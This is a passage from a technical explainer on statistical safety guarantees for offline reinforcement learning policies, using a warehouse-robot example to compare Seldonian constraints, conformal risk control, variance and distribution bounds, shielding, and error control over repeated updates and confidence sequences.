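In the worst case behind the bound, there is a 0.95 probability that the company has a policy that injures someone on one shift in 1,000, and a 0.05 probability that it has one that injures someone on every shift. Over 1,000 shifts, the company should expect about one injury from the first policy and 1,000 from the second. The average is still about 51, but the actual total is almost never close to that.

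| | Independent risk of 5.1% | Shared risk, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Average injuries in 1,000 shifts | 51 | 51 |
| Usual result | 37 to 65 injuries | 0 to 3 injuries (93%) or 1,000 (5%) |
| Chance of no injuries | almost zero | 35% |
| Risk on the second shift after an injury on the first | 5.1% | 98% |
| Risk on the second shift after no injury on the first | 5.1% | 0.1% |

The risk is shared because all 1,000 shifts use the same policy, which came from one set of logs. If those logs were misleading, the policy is bad on every shift. This makes monitoring valuable. In the worst case, a bad policy injures someone on every shift, so the company can identify it on the first shift and switch it off after a single injury. If the risks were independent, the company would learn nothing about the second shift from the first. Real cases are usually harder to detect, because a policy that injures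 someone on one shift in 100 can easily run for weeks before anyone notices a pattern.

If the company copies the policy to many machines at once, it can't learn from the first shift before the others begin. If it installs the policy on 1,000 robots overnight, the worst case is 1,000 injuries on the first day. The same applies to a language model that answers millions of users, since all its answers depend on the same training data.

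If 1,000 companies instead each train a robot on their own logs, bad luck in one warehouse has no effect on the others. About 51 injuries on the first day is then the typical result in the worst case. But the risk is still shared within each warehouse, so nearly all the injuries on the second day would happen at the same 50 or so companies.

### Limiting the merged number directly

Some methods aim at the average over both kinds of chance from the start. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced one that limits the expected loss on the next case, whereas earlier methods had limited risk with high probability, as the Seldonian constraint does. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, gives the rule for losses between 0 and 1. The user chooses a target α and accepts a setting only if

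(sum of the n recorded losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 treats the next case as if it had the worst possible loss. The method assumes that making the setting safer never increases the loss.

In a simple version of the warehouse example, the company has run the candidate itself for n shifts and will switch the robot off if the candidate fails. A target of 0.051 requires 19 injury-free shifts, and a target of 0.002 requires 499. The two-layer guarantees with the same merged bounds needed 3,000 and 6,900. The merged target needs less data because it is a weaker guarantee. For example, a robot that injures someone on one shift in twenty has a 38% chance of completing the 19 shifts without an injury.

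Deriving a two-layer guarantee from a merged limit takes a lot of data. By Markov's inequality, a merged limit of α means that the probability of ending up with a policy whose risk exceeds 0.001 is at most α/0.001. To bring that bound down to 5%, the company would need α = 0.00005, which takes 19,999 injury-free shifts under the conformal rule.

*Conformal Policy Control* concludes that neither type of guarantee is always stronger, and describes high-probability bounds as protection against worst-case outcomes. That overstates the protection, because these bounds limit how often a policy exceeds the threshold but not by how much. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) suggests that a high-probability limit may be more relevant in practice. This is true of the warehouse, where the company will run one policy for many shifts and never see the average over data sets.

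### "No worse than before"

The warehouse threshold is absolute, but many safety constraints, like the one in the insulin experiment, are relative to a baseline. If the constraint is that a new policy must be no more likely than the old one to cause a catastrophe, the probability of a catastrophe in the next episode is at most δ + (1−δ)b, where b is the old policy's probability of catastrophe per episode. This bound holds whether the algorithm returns a new policy or keeps the old one. Without a measurement of b, the bound could be anywhere from δ to 1.

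In the main insulin experiment, the simulated patient had hypoglycaemia 1.02% of the time under the initial policy, or about 15 minutes a day. Thomas and colleagues then gave ten simulated adults the same initial range of doses, which was a poor choice for some of them. Two patients with the same guarantee can therefore have very different risks. If a patient's initial policy causes frequent hypoglycaemia, the constraint may require only an improvement on that policy, as the researchers acknowledge.

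A candidate passes only if a pessimistic estimate of its harm is no higher than an optimistic estimate of the baseline's harm. With 27 candidates and one baseline, each of the 28 bounds uses a failure probability of δ/28. The pessimistic estimate is an absolute limit on the new policy's harm, so the algorithm could report it along with the policy. The optimistic estimate isn't an upper limit on the baseline's harm, so if the algorithm returns NSF, the user needs a separate upper bound on b.

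A bound on the baseline's catastrophe probability is usually easier to get than one on a new policy's, because the baseline generated the logs and its trajectories need no reweighting. For the existing warehouse policy, 24 injuries in 10,000 shifts give an exact 95% upper bound of 0.0034. If the company wants this bound and the policy improvement guarantee to hold together, it has to add the bound's 5% failure probability to δ.

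*Conformal Policy Control* handles the problem by assuming that the baseline's risk is already at or below the target. It suggests a loose target when users know little about the baseline, which weakens the guarantee.

### Do unsafe policies usually miss by only a little?

The 5.1% figure is arguably too high because it is based on the assumption that every unsafe policy is certain to injure someone, and the unsafe policies that pass a valid test tend to be the less dangerous ones.

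For an exact test on the candidate's own shifts, this is right, and the difference is enormous. Suppose the test requires 3,000 injury-free shifts and the candidate's true injury rate is q. The probability that the candidate passes and then injures someone on its first working shift is

q × (1−q)³⁰⁰⁰

An injury on that shift is unlikely when q is small, and the candidate almost never passes when q is large. The product of q and the probability of passing is highest when q is about 1/3,000, where it is only 0.00012. Even if we add the baseline's full risk of 0.0024 for the runs that end in NSF, the total is about 0.0025, most of it from the baseline. This is about one-twentieth of the general bound of 0.052.

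Besides the Seldonian constraint, this calculation requires that we know how quickly the test's pass rate falls as policies get worse, and that the test works as intended. The t-test in the reversing example did not, since in 61% of data sets it passed a policy with an injury rate of 0.1. The risk on the next shift was therefore about 0.061, higher than the supposedly pessimistic 0.051. A change in the warehouse after the company collected its logs could also make a policy much worse than the test indicated.

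A company can get some of the same benefit by adding a second constraint with its own δ. Suppose the probability of returning a policy with an injury rate above 0.001 is at most 5%, and the probability of returning one with a rate above 0.01 is at most 0.1%. If the baseline's rate is no more than 0.001, the bound becomes

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0024

The second constraint requires no extra data here, because a policy with an injury rate of 0.01 would almost never complete 3,000 shifts without an injury. If a physical limit, such as a speed limiter, kept every policy's injury rate below 0.01, the original constraint alone would give a bound of about 0.0015.

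Prior knowledge could also justify a lower risk estimate. Bishop and colleagues describe software that handles 4,602 demands without failing, which supports 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000. That confidence statement alone implies that the probability of failure on the next demand is at most 0.011. A full Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives 0.0002, fifty times lower, but the assessor has to defend the whole prior.

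*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a compromise in which the assessor states only how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of several ranges. The method then finds the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results. As the ranges get narrower, this probability approaches the one a full prior would give.

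An argument that lowers the bound on the probability of an injury in one shift may barely lower the bound for a whole year. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that the worst-case prior depends on the question, and that reusing one for a different question leads to unjustified optimism. Suppose the company can show that unsafe policies never injure someone on more than one shift in 200. The bound for the next shift falls from 0.051 to 0.0012, but the bound on the probability of at least one injury in 1,000 shifts stays at about 65%. A policy that injures someone on one shift in 200 is almost certain to injure someone within 1,000 shifts, and even a policy exactly at the threshold has a 63% chance of doing so.

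## Which guarantees reach beyond the average episode?

Some guarantees bound the variance or the whole distribution of outcomes as well as the average. Others directly bound the expected loss on the next episode, or rule out actions that could lead to dangerous states. These guarantees support different conclusions about a single episode and require different data and assumptions.

Suppose the warehouse company measures cost in dollars. One policy costs $100 on every shift. Another costs nothing on 9,999 shifts out of 10,000 and $1 million on the other one. Both have an expected cost of $100, so both satisfy a Seldonian constraint with c = $100. (This can't happen when the cost is 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise, because the expected cost then determines the whole distribution.)

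### Bounding the variance

The variance of a policy's returns measures how much they differ from one trajectory to the next. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, showed how to bound it using another policy's data:

Pr_D( Var_τ[R(τ) | π] ≤ v ) ≥ 1 − δ

The bound v changes from one data set to another, while the variance is a fixed number defined over all the trajectories policy π might produce.

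Ordinary importance sampling corrects the mean but not the variance. Suppose every shift has a return of exactly 1. The old policy slows down on half of all shifts, and the candidate would slow down on 90%, so the weighted returns are 1.8 for slow shifts and 0.2 for fast ones. Their average is correct at 1, but their variance is 0.64 instead of 0.

Chandak and colleagues instead use the fact that a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

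Var = E[wR²] − (E[wR])²

The variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return, so subtracting a lower bound on the second term from an upper bound on the first gives an upper bound on the variance. If the average squared return is at most 0.50 and the average return is at least 0.60, the variance is at most 0.50 − 0.60² = 0.14. If each bound has 97.5% confidence, the result has at least 95% confidence. The upper bound on the average squared return uses a reversed scale, as in the earlier safety tests.

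A limit on the variance makes very large costs less likely. If a shift's expected cost is at most $100 and the standard deviation is at most $1,000, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of the shift costing $100,000 or more to about 1 in 10,000. The limit on the expected cost alone only guarantees a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

Chandak and colleagues ran 100 trials with δ = 0.05 on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a grid world. The bounds with guaranteed coverage could be very conservative. Bootstrap bounds were tighter but only approximate.

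### Bounding the whole distribution

The universal off-policy estimator (UnO), which Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, introduced, bounds the probability of every possible outcome at once. The paper works with returns, but the same steps apply to costs:

1. Choose a few cost levels, such as $1,000 and $100,000.

2. At each level, give every recorded trajectory its importance weight if its cost is at or below the level, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the new policy's cost stays at or below the level.

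3. Compute a confidence interval for each probability, dividing δ among the levels.

4. Join the intervals into a band. The probability of staying at or below a level can't fall as the level rises, so a lower bound for $1,000 also holds for $2,000, and an upper bound for $100,000 also holds for $50,000.

5. To bound any feature of the distribution, such as its median, find the distribution inside the band that makes this feature as bad as possible.

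If L(x) and U(x) are the lower and upper edges of the band, the guarantee is

Pr_D( L(x) ≤ Pr_τ(C(τ) ≤ x | π) ≤ U(x) for every x ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is over data sets, which determine the band. The inner probability is over the trajectories of a fixed policy, so it applies to a single episode.

Suppose the band shows that at least 99% of shifts cost $1,000 or less and at least 99.9% cost $100,000 or less, and that no shift can cost more than $1 million. In the worst distribution the band allows, 99% of shifts cost $1,000, 0.9% cost $100,000 and 0.1% cost $1 million. The average cost is at most $2,890, and the worst 1% of shifts cost at most $190,000 on average. This second average is the CVaR over one policy's episodes, not over training runs as in the SPIBB experiments. These limits all hold together with 95% confidence because they come from the same band, so the company can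 calculate any number of others from it without dividing δ further.

Rare costs still require a lot of data. With two levels, each gets a failure probability of 2.5%. An exact test then needs about 3,700 shifts, none costing more than $100,000, to establish the 99.9% figure, even if the shifts were recorded under the candidate policy itself. Data from another policy must also meet the usual requirements of importance sampling, including known action probabilities and overlapping support.

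Chandak and colleagues tested UnO on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a partially observable grid world, using δ = 0.05 and 30 trials. Its guaranteed bounds on the mean were competitive with the specialised bound from *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. For the variance, UnO needed as little as about a tenth of the data required by the method of Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, which squares an importance-weighted average and so increases its uncertainty. Bounds on the variance and CVaR needed more data than bounds on the median because they depend more on rare outcomes.

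With only 30 trials, the evidence for 95% coverage comes mainly from the proof.

The band can also allow for a limited change in the environment. If the probability of staying below any cost level changes by at most 0.01, the company can widen the band by 0.01 on each side. But the upper limit on the probability that a shift costs more than $100,000 then rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. In a recommender system where users' interests drifted quickly over 1,000 episodes, a band that ignored the drift didn't contain the true distribution for the next episode. A version that forecast the drift was more accurate, though its coverage is only approximate.

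### Error rates for the data and the next case

The same distinction between bad luck in the data and bad luck in the next case applies to prediction methods. Suppose the company has the costs of 99 shifts under one policy, with no ties. If the next shift comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th in cost, so it has a 5% chance of costing more than the fifth most expensive recorded shift.

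This is conformal prediction. Its guarantee is called marginal because the 5% is an average over both the 99 recorded shifts and the next one. Once the company has its records, the fifth-highest cost is fixed, and the true probability that the next shift's cost exceeds it may not be 5%. In about 2.5% of data sets, that probability is more than 10%.

A training-conditional guarantee has a separate error rate for the data:

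Pr_D( Pr(next cost > limit | D) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

For ε = δ = 0.05, the company must use the second-highest recorded cost as its limit instead of the fifth-highest. It needs at least 59 recorded shifts to set any such limit, compared with 19 for the marginal version. Statisticians have studied these "tolerance limits" since the 1940s.

Risk-controlling prediction sets, which Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021, extend this form from the probability of an error to an average loss:

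Pr_D( E[loss on the next case | D] ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

A medical program might highlight the part of a scan that could contain a tumour. The loss is then the share of the tumour outside the highlighted area. Enlarging that area never increases the loss, and the method relies on this property. A related framework, Learn Then Test, also handles losses without this property. In both, α has the same role as c in the Seldonian constraint.

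### One limit for the data and the next episode

*Conformal Policy Control* applies the marginal approach to choosing a policy. It starts with a policy that is already safe enough and a new one trained for performance, and limits how far the robot's behavior may shift from the safe policy toward the new one.

Suppose the safe policy slows down at a blind corner on 90% of shifts, while the new one does so on only 20%. The new policy is therefore eight times as likely to keep its speed. For each action, the method takes the smaller of

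- the new policy's probability, and

- β times the safe policy's probability.

It then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 2, the two numbers are 0.2 for slowing down and 0.2 for keeping speed, so the robot does each half the time. A β of 8 gives the new policy, and a β of 0.22 gives the safe one. (The limit applies before rescaling. With β = 2, the robot keeps its speed five times as often as under the safe policy.)

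The company can run the mixed policy without retraining anything. The robot draws an action from the new policy, always accepts slowing down, and accepts keeping speed with probability 0.25. If it rejects an action, it draws again.

To choose β, the method reweights the safe policy's records and gradually raises β from its safest value. At each step it calculates the weighted average loss, counting the next episode as if it had the largest possible loss and weight. It stops when this average exceeds the target α and uses the previous β. In the example, the largest weight at β = 2 is 5, so with n injury-free shifts the average is about 5/(n+5). The company needs about 95 such shifts to use β = 2 with α = 0.05, and about 5,000 with α = 0.001.

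If losses lie between 0 and B, the guarantee is

E[loss in the next episode] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × s

This is the single average described earlier, over both the calibration data and the next episode. The term s measures the relative change in β when one calibration record is replaced by another. With α = 0.001 and B = 1, an average change of 0.1% doubles the limit to 0.002. The proof also requires exact weights, which take too much computation in practice, so the experiments use approximations.

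The first experiment adjusts a filter rather than a policy, so it tests a companion method, generalised conformal risk control. The filter removes claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions, with targets from 0.5% to 10% for the average share of false claims among those kept. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method met every target and kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, often far more. One alternative, Learn Then Test, is more cautious partly because it has a separate confidence level.

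The other two experiments adjust policies. In one, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in data on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. It started with 48 records and selected ten more, with a 20% limit on selections that broke an artificial constraint. The method met this limit while improving predictions. In the other, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simplified version of protein design. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were eventually invalid. The method controlled the rate of invalid proposals, and limits above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

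These tolerances suit experiments in which a violation only wastes a measurement, but they provide little evidence about targets such as one injury in 1,000 shifts.

The earlier example of 1,000 companies showed that a limit on the overall average can hold even if some data sets lead to terrible policies. The table adds a case in which the average exceeds the limit but a Seldonian constraint still holds. Both guarantees use an injury rate of 5% as the limit, and the Seldonian version has δ = 0.01.

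| Injury rates under the policies | Average at most 5% | At most 1% of companies above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 960 companies at 0%, 40 at 100% | met (average 4%) | broken (4% of companies) |
| 990 companies at 5%, 10 at 100% | broken (average 5.95%) | met (1% of companies) |

### Forbidding dangerous actions

SPIBB offers little protection if the baseline itself is dangerous. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield, which is a rule that removes risky actions before the algorithm looks for improvements:

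1. The user lists the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions between states, but not the transitions' probabilities.

2. The algorithm uses the data to compute an interval for each transition probability. It divides the permitted failure probability δ among the transitions, so that all the intervals hold together with probability at least 1−δ.

3. For each action, it calculates the highest probability of failure that these intervals allow if the robot afterwards acts as safely as possible. Failure means not reaching a target, or entering an unsafe state first.

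4. It forbids actions whose failure probability isn't below a threshold θ.

5. It divides the baseline's probability for forbidden actions equally among the allowed ones, then runs SPIBB using only allowed actions.

The shield's guarantee is

Pr_D( Pr_τ(failure | action, then the safest actions) ≤ θ for every allowed action ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here the outer probability is over the data, which determine which actions the shield allows. The inner probability is over what happens after the robot takes an allowed action and then follows the safest possible course. A real policy may instead take another risky action.

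Suppose the robot passes ten corners, and at each one keeping its speed causes a crash 1% of the time, while slowing down never does. With θ = 0.02, a shield computed from these exact probabilities would allow the robot to keep its speed at every corner, because the robot could always slow down at the remaining ones. A policy that keeps its speed at all ten crashes in 9.6% of episodes. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that they leave past risk out of the shield to keep the calculation manageable. A policy they call "θ-safe" can therefore fail with probability greater than θ over a whole episode.

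The intervals are also wide unless there are many records. In an environment with 25 states, four actions and four possible outcomes per action, δ = 0.1 gives a margin of ±0.67 after ten records of an action. Narrowing it to ±0.01 takes about 45,000 records. With little data, the shield probably relies more on the user's list of possible transitions than on the estimated probabilities. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the algorithm allows those that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies there.

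Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of four problems: random environments, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes and a simplified Pac-Man game. With small data sets, adding a shield generally improved both the average return and the return in the worst 1% of training runs. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one at every data size. With large data sets, the shielded and unshielded methods tended to reach similar returns.

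These results are only indirect evidence of safety because the main measure was return. Unsafe states had negative rewards, so a negative average return means that a policy sometimes reached them, but a policy with a positive average could have reached them too. The shield also had information about unsafe states and possible transitions that the unshielded methods lacked.

Some shielded policies were safe but of little use. On the frozen lake, small data sets produced policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. More data sometimes lowered the shielded baseline's return, because narrower intervals led the shield to allow more actions.

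### Comparing the guarantees

The table uses the earlier examples to compare what a company could conclude about one shift. The confidence levels apply to a policy chosen without using the test data.

| Method | Conclusion about the next shift | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most $100 | at most a 0.1% chance of costing $100,000 or more, with 95% confidence | costs are never negative |
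| Average and variance bounds | at most a 0.01% chance of the same cost, with 95% confidence for both bounds together | a known maximum cost and enough data on rare costs |
| UnO | a limit on the chance of exceeding any chosen cost, with 95% confidence | enough data near that cost |
| *Conformal Policy Control* | expected loss at most α plus a correction, averaged over data sets | a baseline whose risk is already at most α |
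| Shielding | each allowed action leaves a way to finish with at most a θ chance of failure, with confidence 1−δ | known unsafe states and possible transitions |

The last two rows may not be enough for a company that wants to limit the risk of its own policy, because one averages over other data sets and the other assumes the safest behaviour after each action. UnO is more directly useful here.

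A limit averaged over data sets again needs less data. To limit the probability of injury to 0.001, the conformal rule needs 999 injury-free shifts under the policy itself, while the exact 95% test needs 2,995.

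## How does the risk grow when the policy is updated repeatedly?

The probability that at least one of k updates is unsafe can be as high as kδ. With δ = 0.05, that limit reaches 100% after 20 updates. A company can keep the probability of any unsafe update in a whole series at or below 5%, but the later safety tests then need more data.

### The Daedalus algorithm

Repeated updating is attractive because better policies collect more useful data. In the mountain car experiments of Thomas and colleagues, a single update using 200 trajectories and the approximate bounds gave an average return of about 0.6. Updating after every 50 trajectories, for the same total of 200, gave between 0.7 and 0.86.

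They called their incremental algorithm Daedalus, after the mythical craftsman who urged his son Icarus to be cautious. It keeps a list of policies that count as safe, which at first contains only the initial policy, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy on the list that looks best on the training data, for a fixed number of trajectories.

2. Add one fifth of the new trajectories to the training data and the rest to the test data.

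3. Choose a candidate using the training data, then test it on the test data.

4. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, add it to the list and discard the test data. Otherwise, keep the test data for the next round.

For a marketing experiment in his dissertation, Thomas used 25,000 trajectories per round, which a small company would collect in about a week. At that rate, twenty rounds would take less than five months. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) studies a similar cycle, in which an algorithm deploys a policy, collects a batch of any size and retrains on all the data so far.

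### A misprint in the error bound

Thomas and colleagues guarantee that the probability of Daedalus adding an unsafe policy to its list in any single round is at most δ. For k rounds together, the published paper gave a limit of min(1, 2δ). With δ = 0.05, this limit would be 10% however long the algorithm ran.

Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to min(1, kδ) and thanked Dohyun Kim for finding the mistake. The correct formula was already in Thomas's dissertation. (The paper also uses 2δ, correctly, for an algorithm that tests two policies on the same data, which may be how it ended up in the wrong sentence.)

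The corrected limit comes from the union bound, here applied to rounds instead of to candidates within one run. It holds however the rounds are related. If they were independent, the limit would be lower:

1 − (1−δ)ᵏ

For δ = 0.05 and k = 20, the union bound gives 1 and the formula for independent rounds gives 0.64. The expected number of unsafe updates is at most kδ = 1 whether or not the rounds are independent, because expected values add even when events are dependent. The table shows three possibilities for 20 rounds that each have exactly a 5% chance of an unsafe update.

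| Relationship between the failures | Chance of at least one unsafe update | Expected number of unsafe updates |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen in the same series | 100% | 1 |
| Independent | 64% | 1 |
| All 20 happen or none do | 5% | 1 |

The erratum leaves open whether the independent formula holds for Daedalus, because the rounds share training data.

### When can we multiply the probabilities?

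The rounds are dependent because they share training data. If an early batch happens to make a dangerous shortcut look good, the algorithm may propose similar shortcuts for many rounds. So we can't calculate the probability of 20 safe rounds by raising 0.95 to the 20th power, as we could for 20 unrelated companies.

The formula does hold if every round tests its candidate on new data. A valid test on new data passes an unsafe candidate with probability at most δ, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds and which candidate was chosen using the training data. Each round therefore has at least a 1−δ chance of avoiding an unsafe update, given that all earlier rounds avoided one. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives a probability of at least (1−δ)ᵏ that all k rounds avoid an unsafe update.

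Daedalus keeps its test data until it accepts a policy, so after a rejection it tests the next candidate on some of the same trajectories. The rejection is already evidence about those trajectories, so the multiplication argument no longer applies.

Thomas adds that the guarantee for one round applies to the last of k rounds when that round is considered on its own. This limits the chance that the last round adds an unsafe policy, but not the chance that the company is using one. If an unsafe policy passed in round 3 and every later round returned No Solution Found (NSF), the robot could still be running that policy after round 20.

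### Retesting on growing data

After an NSF, a company may want to collect more data and test the same policy again. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas warn in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) that this invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, which requires a sample size chosen in advance. Interim analyses in drug trials raise the same problem.

Suppose the warehouse company tries out a candidate whose true injury rate is barely above 0.001. It applies the exact 95% test after 2,995 shifts, when a record with no injuries would pass. If the candidate fails, the company tests it again after enough shifts for a record with one injury to pass, then two, and so on.

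| Shifts so far (approximate) | Injuries allowed | Chance that the unsafe policy has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% |
| 4,740 | 1 | 8% |
| 6,290 | 2 | 9% |
| 7,750 | 3 | 11% |
| 9,150 | 4 | 12% |
| 10,510 | 5 | 13% |

Each test is valid on its own, but at least one of the six passes the unsafe policy 13% of the time. This is below the union bound of 30% because the tests share most of their data and so often give the same result. The probability keeps rising with more tests, and a policy close enough to the threshold would almost certainly pass eventually.

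### Reusing test data for new candidates

In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used a variant called Daedalus2, which never discards its test data. The tests become more powerful as the data accumulate, but the theory covers this variant only until the policy first changes.

When the policy is updated repeatedly, old test data can influence new candidates. Each test result determines which policy runs next, and that policy produces the training data used to choose the next candidate. The algorithm then tests this candidate partly on the same trajectories that influenced it. Thomas compares this to forming a hypothesis from some data and then testing it on the same data. He expects the effect to be small, because each test gives only a pass or fail result, and he expects the exact bound to be overcautious enough to outweigh it.

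The 2015 paper reports error rates below 0.6% for Daedalus2, but these may understate the risk over a series of updates. The mountain car results come from 100 runs of each version, so a rate above zero but below 1% is probably a share of rounds, not of whole runs. With about 18 rounds per run, a rate of 0.6% per round would mean an unsafe policy in as many as 11% of runs.

*SNPL* (2025) uses the same data twice in a different way. It selects policies with a rule that depends only weakly on the data, then computes confidence bounds that hold jointly for all the selected policies.

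### Losses against a moving baseline

In safe policy improvement (SPI), the permitted losses ζ add up if each update uses the previous policy as its baseline:

J(π_k) ≥ J(π₀) − (ζ₁ + ζ₂ + … + ζ_k)

Suppose each update lowers the policy's expected return by at most a margin ζ, with probability at least 1−δ. All k updates then stay within this margin with probability at least 1−kδ, but their losses can add up to kζ. If the original policy's expected return is 0.4 and ζ is 0.01, the expected return could be as low as 0.2 after 20 updates, even if every update stays within the margin.

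Comparing every new policy with the original one would limit the total loss to 0.01. Cohen and colleagues' definition of safety allows either choice and also applies to each iteration separately. Keeping the original baseline is harder for SPIBB, because its proof requires data that the baseline collected, and data collected by a new policy don't meet that condition.

A moving baseline can cause problems even when ζ is zero. Suppose an unsafe update is accepted and raises the robot's injury rate from 0.0008 to 0.002. In the next round, a policy with a rate of 0.0018 counts as an improvement, although it would still be unsafe under a fixed threshold of 0.001.

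*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) introduced SEA, an algorithm for contextual bandits, which are problems with one decision per episode. SEA switches to a new policy only if the lower bound on its expected reward is at least as high as the upper bound on the current policy's. Either bound could be wrong, so by the paper's theorem, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1−2δ "at any time t". With δ = 0.05, this probability is at least 90%.

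The 90% confidence applies to a single comparison, but SEA repeats the comparison after every new observation, up to a million times in the experiments. The theorem doesn't limit the chance of a mistake over the whole series. SEA also tests each new policy on the same data it used to learn that policy, whereas the bounds assume the policy was chosen without looking at those data.

In Jagerman and colleagues' experiments on text classification and document ranking, SEA never deployed a worse policy. But a version that compared the two estimates without confidence bounds was also safe in every experiment, so the bounds may not be the reason SEA was safe.

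### Spending δ over time

A company can limit the risk of a whole series by giving each update a share of δ. If it doesn't know how many updates there will be, it can use

δ_k = 6δ / (π²k²)

where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. The shares add up to exactly δ over an unlimited number of updates, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. By the union bound, the probability of ever making an unsafe update is then at most δ.

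For δ = 0.05, the exact warehouse test would need this many shifts without an injury:

| Update | Share of δ | Injury-free shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 3,490 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 6,710 |
| 20 | 0.000076 | 9,480 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 12,700 |

The uncorrected test needs 2,995 shifts, so the 20th update needs about three times as much data. The ratio is the same for Hoeffding's inequality, since both requirements are proportional to ln(1/δ).

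If the company knows it will make exactly 20 updates, it can give each one δ/20. Each test then needs about 5,990 injury-free shifts, fewer than the open-ended schedule requires from the fourth update on. Either way, the company has to fix the shares in advance, or at least set each one before looking at that round's test data.

The same method works for repeated tests of one policy. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) divides the failure probability among possible sample sizes, which adds only a logarithmic term to its bound. The paper leaves tighter methods to future work.

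### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct together with a chosen probability. The difference from an ordinary confidence interval is in what the probability covers:

- Confidence interval: for each sample size n, Pr(μ is in Cₙ) ≥ 1−δ.

- Confidence sequence: Pr(μ is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1−δ.

With a confidence sequence, the company can check the results after every shift and stop whenever it likes. This works because the 5% limit in the betting argument from the section on safety tests holds however long the betting goes on, a result known as Ville's inequality.

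For the warehouse, the company can track an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets half of the current total on each shift being injury-free, at odds that would be fair if the injury rate were 0.001. Each injury-free shift increases the total by about 0.05%, and each injury halves it. If the true rate is 0.001 or higher, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The company can therefore accept the policy as soon as the total reaches $20. This takes about 5,990 shifts without an injury, plus about 1,390 more for each injury.

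An unsafe policy has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, compared with 13% after six rounds of the repeated exact test. But a policy with a perfect record takes twice as long to pass. The size of the bet also matters. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.0008 would usually lose money for this gambler and might never pass. It would do better if the gambler bet a fifth of the total each time, but it would still need about 140,000 shifts on average to pass.

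Karampatziakis and colleagues used confidence sequences for what they call gated deployment. The old policy keeps running while the algorithm uses data from that policy to estimate how much better or worse the new one would be. The new policy takes over as soon as the lower limit on this difference rises above zero. If the upper limit falls below zero, the algorithm discards the new policy.

One test of the method used handwritten digit recognition, where the new policy's accuracy was about 0.17 higher than the old policy's. At δ = 0.01, averaged over five runs, the confidence sequence detected the improvement after 657 observations, all from the old policy. A test that ran both policies needed only 440 observations, but 220 of those came from the untested policy. If that policy had been worse, the users in those 220 cases would have had worse results on average.

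Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, removed two restrictions that matter for repeated updates. The policy that collects the data can change in response to earlier results, and the user doesn't need to know the largest possible importance weight. In their example, most patients in a trial have a one in five chance of getting a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a chance of only one in 1,000. Most weights are about 5, but a bound that depends on the largest possible weight would have to use 1,000. Their bound instead depends on how much the weighted results vary in practice.

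A confidence sequence for one policy doesn't cover a search through many. Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, starts with a fixed list of m candidates and gives each one a confidence sequence at level δ/m. The algorithm drops a candidate when its upper limit falls below another candidate's lower limit. The data needed to find the best policy grow in proportion to

(log m + log log(1/Δ)) / Δ²

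where Δ is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the runner-up. The cost of unlimited checking is the double logarithm, which grows extremely slowly.

Stopping early can save a lot of data. In Molitor's simulations, when the difference between policies was 25% larger than the planners had assumed, the method needed about 20% less data than a fixed-size study. When the difference was two to three times larger, it saved about 60% to 80%. Molitor also reanalysed an experiment on reducing the spread of misinformation among 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. The method could have ruled out two of eight policies after about 1,000 observations, but three still remained at the end.

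### Limiting the share of unsafe updates

A company that makes hundreds of small, reversible updates may be willing to accept a few bad ones. It can then control the false discovery rate among its accepted updates instead of the chance of ever accepting an unsafe one.

Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari proposed a rule for tests that arrive one at a time, which sets each test's level by multiplying its share of δ by one plus the number of updates accepted so far. If the company accepted ten of its first 19 updates, the level for the 20th test rises from 0.000076 to 0.00084, and the number of injury-free shifts the test needs falls from 9,480 to about 7,080. If every test uses fresh data, the false discovery rate stays at or below 5%.

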